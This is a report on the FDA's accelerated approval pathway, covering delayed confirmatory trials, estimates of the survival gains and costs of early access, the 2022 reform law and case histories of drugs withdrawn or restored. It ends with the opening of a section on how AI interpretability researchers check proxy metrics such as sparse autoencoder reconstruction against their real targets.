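Early approval itself contributes to the delay. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from their doctor, so they have less reason to join a trial that might assign them to the control group. The company is already earning money from the drug and has little to gain from a trial that might fail.

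Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that evidence of side effects often accumulates faster than evidence of benefit. In a trial, a safety board watches for this and can stop treatment, as happened in CAST, but nobody does the same for patients who are prescribed the drug in the meantime.

FDA has long said that most required studies are on schedule. When Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 percent of 614 studies required in 2009 and 2010 had never started, FDA answered that 88 percent of all its required studies were on their original schedules, according to The Rheumatologist. The figures can both be right because FDA counts a study that has not started as on schedule until it misses a deadline.

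The same argument recurred in 2026. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes an April report in which FDA said most companies had met their obligations in fiscal year 2024. In July, RAPS summarised a *JAMA Network Open* article which found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them. But in September, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) presented a KFF Health News analysis of FDA data that found hundreds of studies of drugs and medical devices behind schedule. In its opening example, a safety study of a drug for rare autoimmune diseases had enrolled 21 of 300 planned patients about four years after approval.

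These three findings are more compatible than they seem. In a hypothetical case where 2,000 studies were open and 85 percent were on time, 300 would still be late. None of the findings is specific to accelerated approval. FDA also orders studies of side effects and of use in children, and those can be on time while the trials meant to confirm benefit are late. Deshmukh's figure is more relevant here because it covers only accelerated approvals.

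It is hard to establish whether the delays are getting shorter, because published analyses disagree. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs in which the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. Liu and colleagues found a rise from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. One likely reason for the disagreement is that such averages include only cases already decided. A drug approved in 2022 can enter a 2024 average only if FDA converted it within two years, so the average leaves out slower cases.

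Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but this comparison has the same problem, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by 2024. The number of withdrawals is better evidence that the FDA has become stricter. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, six cancer uses lost their approval between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have lost it since.

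### Lost leverage after conversion

FDA can threaten to withdraw an approval while it is accelerated. Cliff says that FDA gives up much of this leverage when it converts the approval to a regular one, because getting further trials finished on time and removing the drug both become harder. Liu made the same point to RAPS about drugs for other diseases. He thinks that if FDA has not required a trial of patient outcomes by the time of conversion, one will probably never happen, since the company would be risking a negative result for no reward. FDA can still order a study of a serious safety risk, but such a study would not test whether the drug works.

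In 63 percent of the conversions that Liu and colleagues studied, the regular approval was for a different use from the accelerated one, usually a broader group of patients or an earlier stage of treatment. Companies have a practical reason to run trials in healthier patients, since those who have run out of other options may be hard to recruit once the drug is on sale. A good result in healthier patients makes a benefit in sicker ones more likely, but doesn't demonstrate it. If the trial fails, doctors learn even less about the patients for whom FDA first approved the drug.

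### Who gained from early access

An audit that counts approvals gives equal weight to a drug that a hundred people take and one that tens of thousands take. Naci and colleagues estimated how many people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, received each drug early and how much longer they lived. They defined early access as the time between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if that came first.

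Medicare publishes how many people take a drug but not what they take it for, so the team estimated the uses from the claims of one large private insurer. For the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin, traditional Medicare reported 645 users in 2013. From the claims, the team estimated that 85 percent were new users and that half of those took the drug for the use that had accelerated approval, which gives 274 patients. Traditional Medicare covered 72 percent of beneficiaries, so the team scaled the estimate up to 381 for all of Medicare.

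They then took median survival with and without each drug from the trials, fitted a curve to each, and added up the extra months of life through 2022. If a drug had no survival data, they assumed no gain.

By this method, 178,708 people got early access to the 90 uses. Of these, 45.3 percent took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, 48.2 percent for a use without one, and the rest for a use whose effect on survival was unknown. Together they gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

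The gains behind this average were very uneven. Three approvals account for 68.4 percent of the total: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and a lung cancer combination of pemetrexed, carboplatin and pembrolizumab. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab both block a signal that restrains immune cells, so about two thirds of the measured benefit of nine years of accelerated approvals depended on one discovery. The other 87 uses shared about 24,000 life years. An audit of a decade without these two drugs would have found much less benefit, and one good new class of drugs could make the next decade look excellent. Naci and colleagues estimate no gain from 41 of the 90 uses and a loss from four.

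Early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 acceptable. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer, because the 31,245 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 years, or about 19 days each.

The gain from early access was small, even though three of the six breast cancer uses prolonged survival, because FDA settled the status of those three in an average of 16 months, compared with 36 months for the three without a survival benefit. The effective drugs soon left the early-access period, while the others stayed in it and more patients took them. The small gain partly reflects the counting method, which excludes life years after conversion to regular approval. But patients also spent longer on the unproven drugs than they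 needed to.

An industry-sponsored study had produced a much larger total, 263,000 life years among 911,000 patients. Naci and colleagues object that it left out 47 percent of the eligible uses, took patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and relied partly on non-randomised trials. These criticisms are fair, but the two estimates are closer per patient than in total. The industry study's estimate is about three and a half months per patient, which is less than the five months estimated by Naci and colleagues. Much of the gap between the totals arises because the industry study was not limited to Medicare and so included more patients.

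Naci's figures could be too high, because the team counted survival gains even when they were not statistically significant and did not subtract harm from drugs that later failed. They could also be too low, because the team left out any life gained after 2022 and all drugs that had only single-group trials, though some of those drugs may work well.

### What would have happened without early approval

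To estimate the gain, Naci and colleagues assumed that without accelerated approval, each drug would have arrived on the date of FDA's final decision. That is a reasonable starting point, but the drug might have arrived sooner, making the real gain smaller, because a company that could not sell its drug early would have had a strong reason to hurry and patients would have been easier to recruit. When the team capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life year fell to about $179,000. The cap would mostly affect the drugs that had waited longest for a decision, which in breast cancer at least were the less useful ones.

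Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that accelerated approval lets small companies earn revenue sooner, and that some treatments might not otherwise be developed. If an effective drug would not exist without the pathway, then all the life years it ever produces count as benefits of the pathway, and Naci's estimate is far too low. However, some drugs for rare diseases have reached patients through regular approval, including the first drug for spinal muscular atrophy.

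Audits cannot show whether accelerated approval has, on balance, saved lives or led to more deaths. The audits cover only drugs that companies developed under the existing rules, with no control group of similar drugs developed without those rules. They do provide good evidence of how often FDA converts accelerated approvals to regular ones, how late the confirmatory trials are, and what data support the conversions. Any claim about the pathway's net effect on lives requires an assumption about what companies would otherwise have done.

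### Surrogates in regular approvals

Audits of accelerated approval also leave out the regular approvals that rest on a surrogate and require no confirmatory trial, the group that most worried Shkabari's team. Al-Faruque reports that only a little over a quarter of the 385 cancer approvals in the team's July 2026 study were accelerated. The evidence behind approvals also became weaker, as the share that rested on a trial with no control group rose from 12.9 percent between 2006 and 2010 to 37.2 percent between 2021 and 2025.

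Sixty percent of the 385 were new uses for drugs already on the market. This makes the trend somewhat less alarming because doctors already know these drugs' common side effects, but they still don't know whether the drugs help patients with the new disease. The gap also extends beyond cancer. Eglovitch (2024) describes a *JAMA* study of drugs that FDA had designated as breakthroughs. FDA often required no further study when it gave these drugs regular approval based on a surrogate.

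Accelerated approval at least officially marks a drug as unproven, but regular approval on the same kind of evidence gives doctors and patients no sign that anything remains to be shown.

### The 2022 reform law

Congress changed several parts of the accelerated approval pathway in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The audits had supplied the figures on delay, but much of the political pressure came from a single drug, aducanumab, whose approval for Alzheimer's disease in 2021 set off a congressional investigation.

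FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it grants accelerated approval. This addresses late starts and helps recruitment, because patients can join before the drug is available outside the trial. Naci and colleagues cite evidence that decisions come faster when trials are already under way at approval, though this may be partly because companies that start early are better organised or more confident in their drugs.

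During the trial, companies must now report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. FDA can learn of a stalled trial sooner if its staff read the reports and follow up.

After a failure, FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug. Most companies give up an approval when FDA asks, and only three have ever contested a withdrawal. Two of those disputes began before the law and lasted 11 and 30 months, while the third, under the new procedure, took seven. The shorter time is encouraging, but it is one case, and Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called that decision relatively easy, according to AHCJ's *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA's accelerated drug approval process*.

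The law set up a council within FDA to make the agency's divisions apply accelerated approval consistently. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that the council's 2023 report gave few details of its work.

After the study by Liu and colleagues came out, an FDA spokesperson responded that the law's changes let the agency withdraw approvals more quickly when appropriate (Medical Xpress, 2024). But FDA had started removing failed cancer approvals in 2021, before it had these powers, so the law can't explain the whole rise in withdrawals.

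Kesselheim doubted from the start that the wording was tight enough. He said in *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (Lupkin, 2023) that it left "wiggle room", and that there is no reason for a drug to stay on the market once its confirmatory trial fails. Most of the people ICER interviewed for its white paper were more willing to let a drug stay, at least when the trial's result was ambiguous. Kesselheim's rule is clearly right when a large, well-run trial finds no benefit. It is harder to apply if the trial was too small to detect a benefit, or if many control patients switched to the drug. But companies can exploit that difficulty, because a badly designed trial is more likely to give an ambiguous result.

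The law mostly addresses delay. It doesn't require a confirmatory trial to measure survival or quality of life, so FDA can still convert an accelerated approval to a regular one based on a second surrogate. Naci and colleagues argue that a timely conversion is not enough if the evidence for it is weak.

### Guidance and enforcement since the law

FDA has since said that it will consider a trial under way if the company has set a realistic completion date, has begun to enrol patients and can show progress towards finishing on time. Exemptions are supposed to be rare. A drug's label must also describe the uncertainty about its benefit.

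For cancer drugs, the FDA now prefers randomised trials to single-group ones, even for the initial approval. It also encourages companies to use one trial for both accelerated approval and conversion to regular approval. The company enrols patients into two groups, applies for accelerated approval based on an early marker, and keeps following the same patients until it has a result for conversion. The myeloma drug iberdomide followed this pattern in 2026. With this design, the company doesn't have to recruit a new control group after the drug goes on sale, but patients already in the control group can still leave to get the drug elsewhere.

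FDA has already made an exception for a rare disease to the rule that confirmatory trials start early. In September 2025, it granted accelerated approval to a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The drug's maker had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval, and had until early 2026 to begin enrolment. Such an exemption is understandable when a company can't afford the trial without the approval, but it allows what the law was meant to end, which is the sale of a drug before its confirmatory trial has started.

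In October 2026, FDA introduced a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs. One analyst expected it to make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). Evidence requirements across the agency had already been loosening. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each new drug had declined steadily since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one.

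Most of the new powers are discretionary, so their use depends on who runs FDA and how many people work there. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). Some analysts expected it to have no full-time head for the rest of the president's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 1 December 2026). In September, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute announced a panel titled *The Unfinished Business of Reforming the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

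The first drugs approved under the law date from 2023. If auditors give companies five years to finish their trials, as Liu and colleagues did, they can't judge whether the law worked until 2028.

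## Case histories of approvals withdrawn, kept or restored

Audits show how many accelerated approvals end in withdrawal, but not why a drug failed or why some failed drugs stayed on sale for years. Histories of individual drugs are more useful for that. The best-documented ones mostly involve disputed approvals, which are not typical, since most approvals that reach a decision become regular ones and companies rarely contest a withdrawal. These cases can show how an approval goes wrong and gets corrected, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

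### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Genentech was already selling it for colon and lung cancer when the company applied to add advanced breast cancer. The application relied on the E2100 trial, in which adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months. FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, partly because women who received bevacizumab did not live significantly longer, but FDA granted accelerated approval two months later.

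Genentech offered two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON-1, as confirmation. They paired bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, set out the results:

| Trial and chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
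|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The effects on progression were all statistically significant, but none of the effects on survival was. Across the three trials, 37 percent of women on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 23 percent on chemotherapy alone. The advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in July 2010, and FDA proposed it that December.

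The head of FDA's cancer drug office gave the reasons in a memo, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010). To keep the approval, Genentech had to show that the drug either extended survival or delayed progression about as much as it had in E2100. Pazdur suspected that the E2100 result was a "random high". The investigators had stopped the trial early, after 357 of 546 planned events. When a trial is stopped because its interim results look impressive, chance is more likely to have inflated those results.

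Genentech asked for a hearing, which FDA held over two days in June 2011. The company's main scientific argument was that bevacizumab worked especially well with paclitaxel, which the later trials had hardly tested. Pazdur had already written in his memo that Genentech itself proposed AVADO and RIBBON-1 as confirmation, expecting that the effect would not depend on the chemotherapy. He added that no laboratory or clinical evidence pointed to a special interaction between bevacizumab and paclitaxel.

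The public testimony was mostly about individual patients. Around 17,000 women were taking bevacizumab for breast cancer, and some who had done well on it called themselves "super-responders". Women take bevacizumab with chemotherapy, so one woman's recovery can't show which drug helped her. Nobody had found a way to identify responders in advance, either. Vitry and colleagues add that women who had died could not testify. One speaker from a survivors' group made the same point by describing a member who had suffered a brain haemorrhage.

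The advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, and FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, ended Avastin's breast cancer approval in November 2011. According to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*, Genentech chose not to appeal and planned a new study. European regulators reviewed the same trials and kept the approval for use with paclitaxel.

American doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reports that Medicare said it would keep paying for the drug. A leading guideline panel voted 24 to 0 to keep recommending it. Yet use among 570 American cancer doctors had already fallen by 37 percent by November 2010, and by 63 percent just before the official withdrawal. Neither guidelines nor insurance rules had changed enough to explain the fall, so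 the trial results and FDA's public doubts probably caused most of it.

A later trial, MERiDiAN, tested bevacizumab with paclitaxel again. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports median progression-free survival of 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without it. The women given bevacizumab did about as well as those in E2100, but the control group did much better than E2100's, whose median was only 5.9 months. This is strong evidence against Genentech's argument about paclitaxel.

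### Hydroxyprogesterone for preterm birth

Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena) is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly into pregnant women who had already had a preterm birth. *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth* reports that in the first large trial, of 463 women, 36.3 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 percent of those on placebo. The trial was not designed to assess the babies' health, which was the outcome that mattered. The FDA accepted the reduction in preterm births as reasonably likely to predict healthier babies and granted accelerated approval in February 2011.

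The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries and ran from 2009 to 2018. Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, report that 11.0 percent of women on the drug and 11.5 percent on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. Death or a serious complication occurred in 5.6 percent of babies in the drug group and 5.0 percent in the placebo group. The drug therefore failed to improve either the marker (birth before 35 weeks) or the outcome (the babies' health).

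The drug's popularity had made PROLONG harder to run, because American obstetricians already treated the injections as standard care and few American women joined. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* reports that 22 percent of participants were American and 61 percent were from Russia and Ukraine. The women were also at lower risk than the investigators had expected when they planned for 30 percent of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks. The company could then argue that the trial had tested the wrong women. FDA's approval was only partly responsible for the drug's popularity, because professional societies had recommended the injections since 2008.

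FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 in 2019 for withdrawing Makena, according to *More study needed, adcom says in voting for Makena withdrawal* (Serebrov, 2022). FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. FDA took ten months to grant the request, and preparations for the hearing, including disputes over documents, took another fourteen months.

Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, describes the three-day hearing of October 2022. Covis, which by then owned the drug, conceded that PROLONG had not shown a benefit for babies. It still wanted to keep the drug on sale for a narrower group of high-risk women while it ran another trial. It gave several reasons:

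- PROLONG's women were at low risk, so the trial had too little power. Ellenberg, a member of the advisory committee, replied that the results would at least have leaned towards a benefit if lack of power were the problem, and overall they did not.
- A high-risk subgroup seemed to benefit. It contained 87 of the 1,708 women, and Covis had picked it out after seeing the data. FDA staff found little evidence in either trial that women at higher risk responded better.
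- Black women have more preterm births and would lose their only option. Several committee members replied that an unmet need is no reason to offer a drug without good evidence that it works.
- A new trial would be easier if the drug stayed on sale. The patient representative said that she would find a way to get an approved drug rather than let a trial assign her at random. One member expected the opposite, that withdrawal would scare women away from a trial.

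The replies were stronger, though PROLONG didn't prove the drug useless. Among the 391 American women, 15.6 percent on the drug and 17.6 percent on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. The confidence interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a harm. Ellenberg thought the two trials together left doctors as uncertain about the drug as they had been before anyone studied it.

The committee voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the market during a new trial. Covis complained that the wording of the question kept members from voting on its proposal for a narrower use (Pink Sheet, *Makena Panel Vote Adversely Influenced By Framing Of Withdrawal Question, Covis Says*). FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval in April 2023. Fortune (2023) called it the first time FDA had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market (bevacizumab had lost only one of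 its uses). By the company's figures, use had already fallen 45 percent since PROLONG was published.

For both bevacizumab and hydroxyprogesterone, later trials found a much smaller effect on the surrogate marker than the first trial had, or none. Investigators had stopped each first trial early because the marker results looked so good, and its control group had done unusually badly. Both cases are usually presented as being about surrogates, but this more basic problem came first, and a second trial of the same marker would have exposed it without measuring the outcome.

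### Melphalan flufenamide and olaparib

Melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) is a chemotherapy drug attached to a peptide that helps it enter cancer cells. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2021 for myeloma patients who had already had at least four treatments, because 24 percent of 97 such patients responded.

Five months later FDA warned doctors that the confirmatory trial, OCEAN, showed an increased risk of death. OCEAN compared the drug with pomalidomide, an established treatment, in 495 patients. The trial met its main goal, with median progression-free survival of 6.8 months on the new drug and 4.9 months on pomalidomide. But median overall survival was shorter on the new drug, at 19.8 months against 25.0. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.44, so the drug may not have shortened lives overall, but there was no sign that delaying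 the cancer had lengthened them.

The manufacturer, Oncopeptides, stopped American sales in October 2021 but then defended the approval, arguing that the danger was confined to patients with a previous stem cell transplant. Among the other patients, median survival was 21.6 months with the drug and 16.5 months in the comparison group. The European Commission approved the drug in August 2022, excluding patients whose cancer had returned within three years of a transplant. The next month, FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits for the group approved in the United States.

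This was the first accelerated approval withdrawn under the faster procedure in the 2022 law, and the third that FDA itself had withdrawn, according to *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024). Oncopeptides received a notice with FDA's reasons, met the official standing in for the commissioner and submitted a written appeal, Healthcare Finance News reported. FDA did not have to hold another public hearing. The official, Peter Marks, ran FDA's centre for biological products and had no part in the original proposal. He told a conference that everyone involved had known what had to happen and when, according to Pink Sheet.

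Marks withdrew the approval in February 2024, seven months after FDA formally proposed doing so. Oncopeptides had stopped selling the drug more than two years earlier, so probably few Americans took it during the dispute.

Olaparib's marker and survival results also diverged. In December 2014 FDA approved it for advanced ovarian cancer in women with an inherited BRCA mutation, based on response rate in a single-group trial of 137 patients. The confirmatory trial, SOLO-3, randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy. The marker result held up, with tumours shrinking in 72 percent of patients on olaparib and 51 percent on chemotherapy. But among women who had received at least three earlier rounds of chemotherapy, median survival was 29.9 months with olaparib and 39.4 months with chemotherapy. That difference could be due to chance, because the hazard ratio of 1.33 had a confidence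 interval from 0.84 to 2.18. The manufacturer withdrew the approval for this use in 2022 and kept others. Zettler (2025), in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, cites olaparib as an example of why confirmatory trials need to finish on time.

### Lurbinectedin for small cell lung cancer

The FDA gave lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy. In a trial without a control group, tumours had shrunk in about a third of 105 patients.

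Measurement error probably doesn't explain what followed. Doctors who know what a patient is taking might see shrinkage that isn't there, so companies often have independent reviewers also read the scans. Zettler compared the two sets of readings in the trials behind 20 recent cancer approvals, including this one, and found no overall difference. The tumours probably did shrink, but the trial couldn't show whether patients lived longer than they would have on other chemotherapy.

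An earlier randomised trial had already failed to show longer survival by the end of 2020. It used a lower dose of lurbinectedin together with another drug, so it left the approved treatment untested. The company that sells lurbinectedin, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, then needed a new trial, and this one, LAGOON, enrolled 724 people. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, gives the results that Jazz announced on 12 June 2026:

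| Treatment | Patients | Median overall survival | Severe treatment-related side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurbinectedin alone | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
| Lower-dose lurbinectedin with irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
| Topotecan or irinotecan | 242 | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

Lurbinectedin alone was much easier to tolerate, which would have been a good reason to keep the approval if survival had been equal. But median survival was two months shorter, which made the approval hard to defend. Jazz didn't try to defend it, and in August said it would ask FDA to remove the use. The approval ended on 30 September.

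Jazz kept its approval for a second use of lurbinectedin, in a group of patients that LAGOON did not study. In October 2025 FDA had approved the drug with atezolizumab, an immunotherapy, as maintenance treatment for patients whose cancer had not grown during their first chemotherapy. That approval was based on a separate randomised trial, in which median survival was 13.2 months with the combination and 10.6 months with atezolizumab alone.

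### Aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease

Biogen tested aducanumab in two large trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, patients on the high dose in one trial were found to have declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

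Biogen asked for regular approval based on the trial with the more favorable results. In November 2020, FDA asked its advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given the other results. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. FDA staff said at the meeting that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint.

In June 2021 FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques. It had never asked its advisers whether to approve the drug on that basis. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who had audited accelerated approvals. FDA gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial.

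The scientific case that removing amyloid might help was reasonable, and later trials of lecanemab and donanemab strengthened it. The way FDA approved aducanumab is much harder to defend, because Biogen had already tested the drug's effect on patients in two trials, with conflicting results, and FDA approved it based on amyloid reduction without resolving the conflict. About 35 percent of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

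Insurers and doctors largely ignored the approval. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Its revenue from the drug in 2021 was about $3 million, and in 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which left unresolved whether the drug worked. It said the reason was a change of business priorities rather than safety or effectiveness.

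### Drugs that came back

**Gefitinib** (Iressa) blocks EGFR, a protein that drives the growth of some lung cancers. FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2003 because tumours shrank in about 10 percent of 142 patients who had no other treatments left. In the follow-up trial of 1,692 patients, median survival was 5.6 months with gefitinib and 5.1 months with placebo, a difference that chance could explain. In 2005 FDA restricted the drug to trial participants and people already benefiting from it, and in 2012 the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, gave up the approval.

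By then researchers knew why so few patients had responded. In 2004 two teams in Boston had found that most tumours that shrank on gefitinib carried mutations in the EGFR gene, found in only about a tenth of Western patients. A trial in East Asia, where the mutations are much more common, then compared gefitinib with chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.48 in patients with a mutation and 2.85 in those without one, so gefitinib was much better than chemotherapy for the first group and much worse for the second. The overall result of a trial that mixed the two groups would only be an average of these opposite effects.

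FDA approved gefitinib again in 2015, for patients whose tumours test positive for the common mutations. The main evidence was again a response rate, 50 percent among 106 patients. In the East Asian trial, patients with a mutation lived about equally long whether they started with gefitinib or chemotherapy, probably because many in the chemotherapy group later took a drug like gefitinib.

**Gemtuzumab ozogamicin** (Mylotarg) is a toxin attached to an antibody that binds to leukaemia cells. FDA approved it in 2000 for older patients with relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, about a quarter of whom went into remission on the drug. The confirmatory trial tested it alongside chemotherapy in newly diagnosed patients. Remission rates were 69 percent with the drug and 70 percent without it. About 5 percent of patients on the drug died during the first phase of treatment, compared with 1 percent of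 the others. Investigators stopped the trial in 2009, and Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010 at FDA's request.

French researchers had meanwhile been giving three smaller doses over a week. In their trial of 280 patients, the median time until treatment failure, relapse or death was 17.3 months with gemtuzumab and 9.5 months without it. A 2014 pooled analysis of five trials also found longer survival. Among patients whose leukaemia had favourable genetics, survival at six years was about 21 percentage points higher with the drug. FDA approved the lower-dose schedule in 2017.

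**Belantamab mafodotin** (Blenrep) uses a similar design against myeloma. FDA approved it in August 2020 because 31 percent of 97 heavily treated patients responded. In its confirmatory trial, it did not delay progression compared with pomalidomide (hazard ratio 1.03). GSK, the manufacturer, reported this in November 2022 and began withdrawing the drug two weeks later at FDA's request.

GSK was already running another trial, in 494 patients at an earlier stage of the disease, that compared belantamab plus two standard drugs with daratumumab plus the same two drugs. Median progression-free survival was 36.6 months with belantamab and 13.4 months with daratumumab, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.58. In July 2025 FDA's advisers voted 5 to 3 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks at the proposed dose, mainly because the drug damages the surface of the eye in most patients. FDA approved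 the combination that October, but only for patients who had already had at least two treatments.

### Why some withdrawals took years

For five of the drugs, the wait for a trial result can be separated from the time FDA and the company then took to act on it. The result dates are approximate because some results became public before the advisers reviewed them.

| Drug | Approval to failed trial | Failed trial to withdrawal | Did the company contest it? |
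|---|---|---|---|
| Lurbinectedin | 6 years | under 4 months | No |
| Gemtuzumab | 9 years 3 months | 10 months | No |
| Bevacizumab | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 4 months | Yes |
| Melphalan flufenamide | 5 months | 2 years 7 months | Yes |
| Hydroxyprogesterone | 8 years 8 months | 3 years 5 months | Yes |

Withdrawal was quick when the company agreed to it. Even the faster contested procedure took longer than the uncontested withdrawal of lurbinectedin. Money probably explains part of the difference. Jazz still had another use for lurbinectedin, and GSK had further trials of belantamab. For the owner of hydroxyprogesterone, withdrawal meant losing the product entirely. Genentech had other uses for bevacizumab but still contested the withdrawal, which threatened nearly $1 billion of projected sales.

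Clear results also helped. LAGOON measured survival in the patients FDA had approved the drug for, at the approved dose, so there was little to dispute. PROLONG's participants differed from the typical American patient, and OCEAN's results differed between subgroups, which gave each company an argument for keeping some patients on the drug.

Patients' support can also keep a drug on sale. Covis cited midodrine, which raises blood pressure in people who feel faint when they stand up. FDA proposed to withdraw it in 2010 because nobody had confirmed its benefit, then backed down within weeks after patients and doctors objected. Gefitinib, which Covis also cited, is a poor precedent for continued sale because FDA had barred almost all new patients from taking it.

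For lurbinectedin, gemtuzumab and hydroxyprogesterone, the wait for the trial was much longer than the withdrawal. A faster legal procedure can't recover those years.

### When losing approval was a mistake

Belantamab came back in a combination rather than alone, and gefitinib came back for patients selected by a genetic test, so their returns do not prove that FDA was wrong to remove them. The 2005 restriction on gefitinib left out some people with the relevant mutation, but they could take erlotinib, a similar drug that FDA had approved in 2004 after it prolonged survival.

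The subgroup that led to gefitinib's return also had stronger evidence behind it than the one Covis proposed for hydroxyprogesterone. Laboratory work explained why the mutation should matter, and separate teams found the same pattern. Without that evidence, FDA would have been right to distrust a claim about gefitinib based on a small subgroup picked out after the trial had failed.

Gemtuzumab is the closest to a mistaken withdrawal. The trial that ended its approval was a poor test because patients in the gemtuzumab group received a lower dose of one of the chemotherapy drugs than the control group. The death rate in the control group was also unusually low, which made gemtuzumab look more dangerous. Still, in 2010 FDA had evidence of early deaths and none of benefit, so its request for withdrawal was reasonable. The larger error was the delay in bringing the drug back to American patients,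 who waited until 2017 even though the French trial's results were public by the end of 2011.

Better evidence for all three drugs came from trials abroad or from trials that had enrolled their patients before the drug lost its approval. So these cases don't show whether a company can recruit American patients for a new trial once its drug is off the market, which was disputed at the Makena hearing.

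## AI safety experiments that compared a metric with its target

The OCEAN trial measured both progression and survival, and showed that melphalan flufenamide delayed the progression of myeloma without lengthening lives. AI safety researchers have run a few similar experiments. They apply a technique, record the field's usual metric, and then measure something closer to what they care about.

These experiments usually compare one test with another that is harder or less familiar, and none of them measures behaviour in real use. The comparison is therefore more like checking response rate against progression-free survival than against deaths. If the tests disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to real use, but both may be poor guides even if they agree.

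### Reconstruction scores in interpretability

Sparse autoencoders, the tools that rebuild a snapshot of a model's internal activity from a dictionary of features, are supposed to reveal the concepts a model works with. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the features against, so researchers train the autoencoder on two stand-ins: accurate reconstruction and sparsity, or how few features are active at once. Sparsity matters because a person can read 50 active features but not 5,000. In the basic version, training minimises

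‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*hᵢ*|

where *x* is the snapshot, *x̂* the rebuilt copy, *hᵢ* the strength of feature *i*, and λ a number that sets how heavily active features count against the result.

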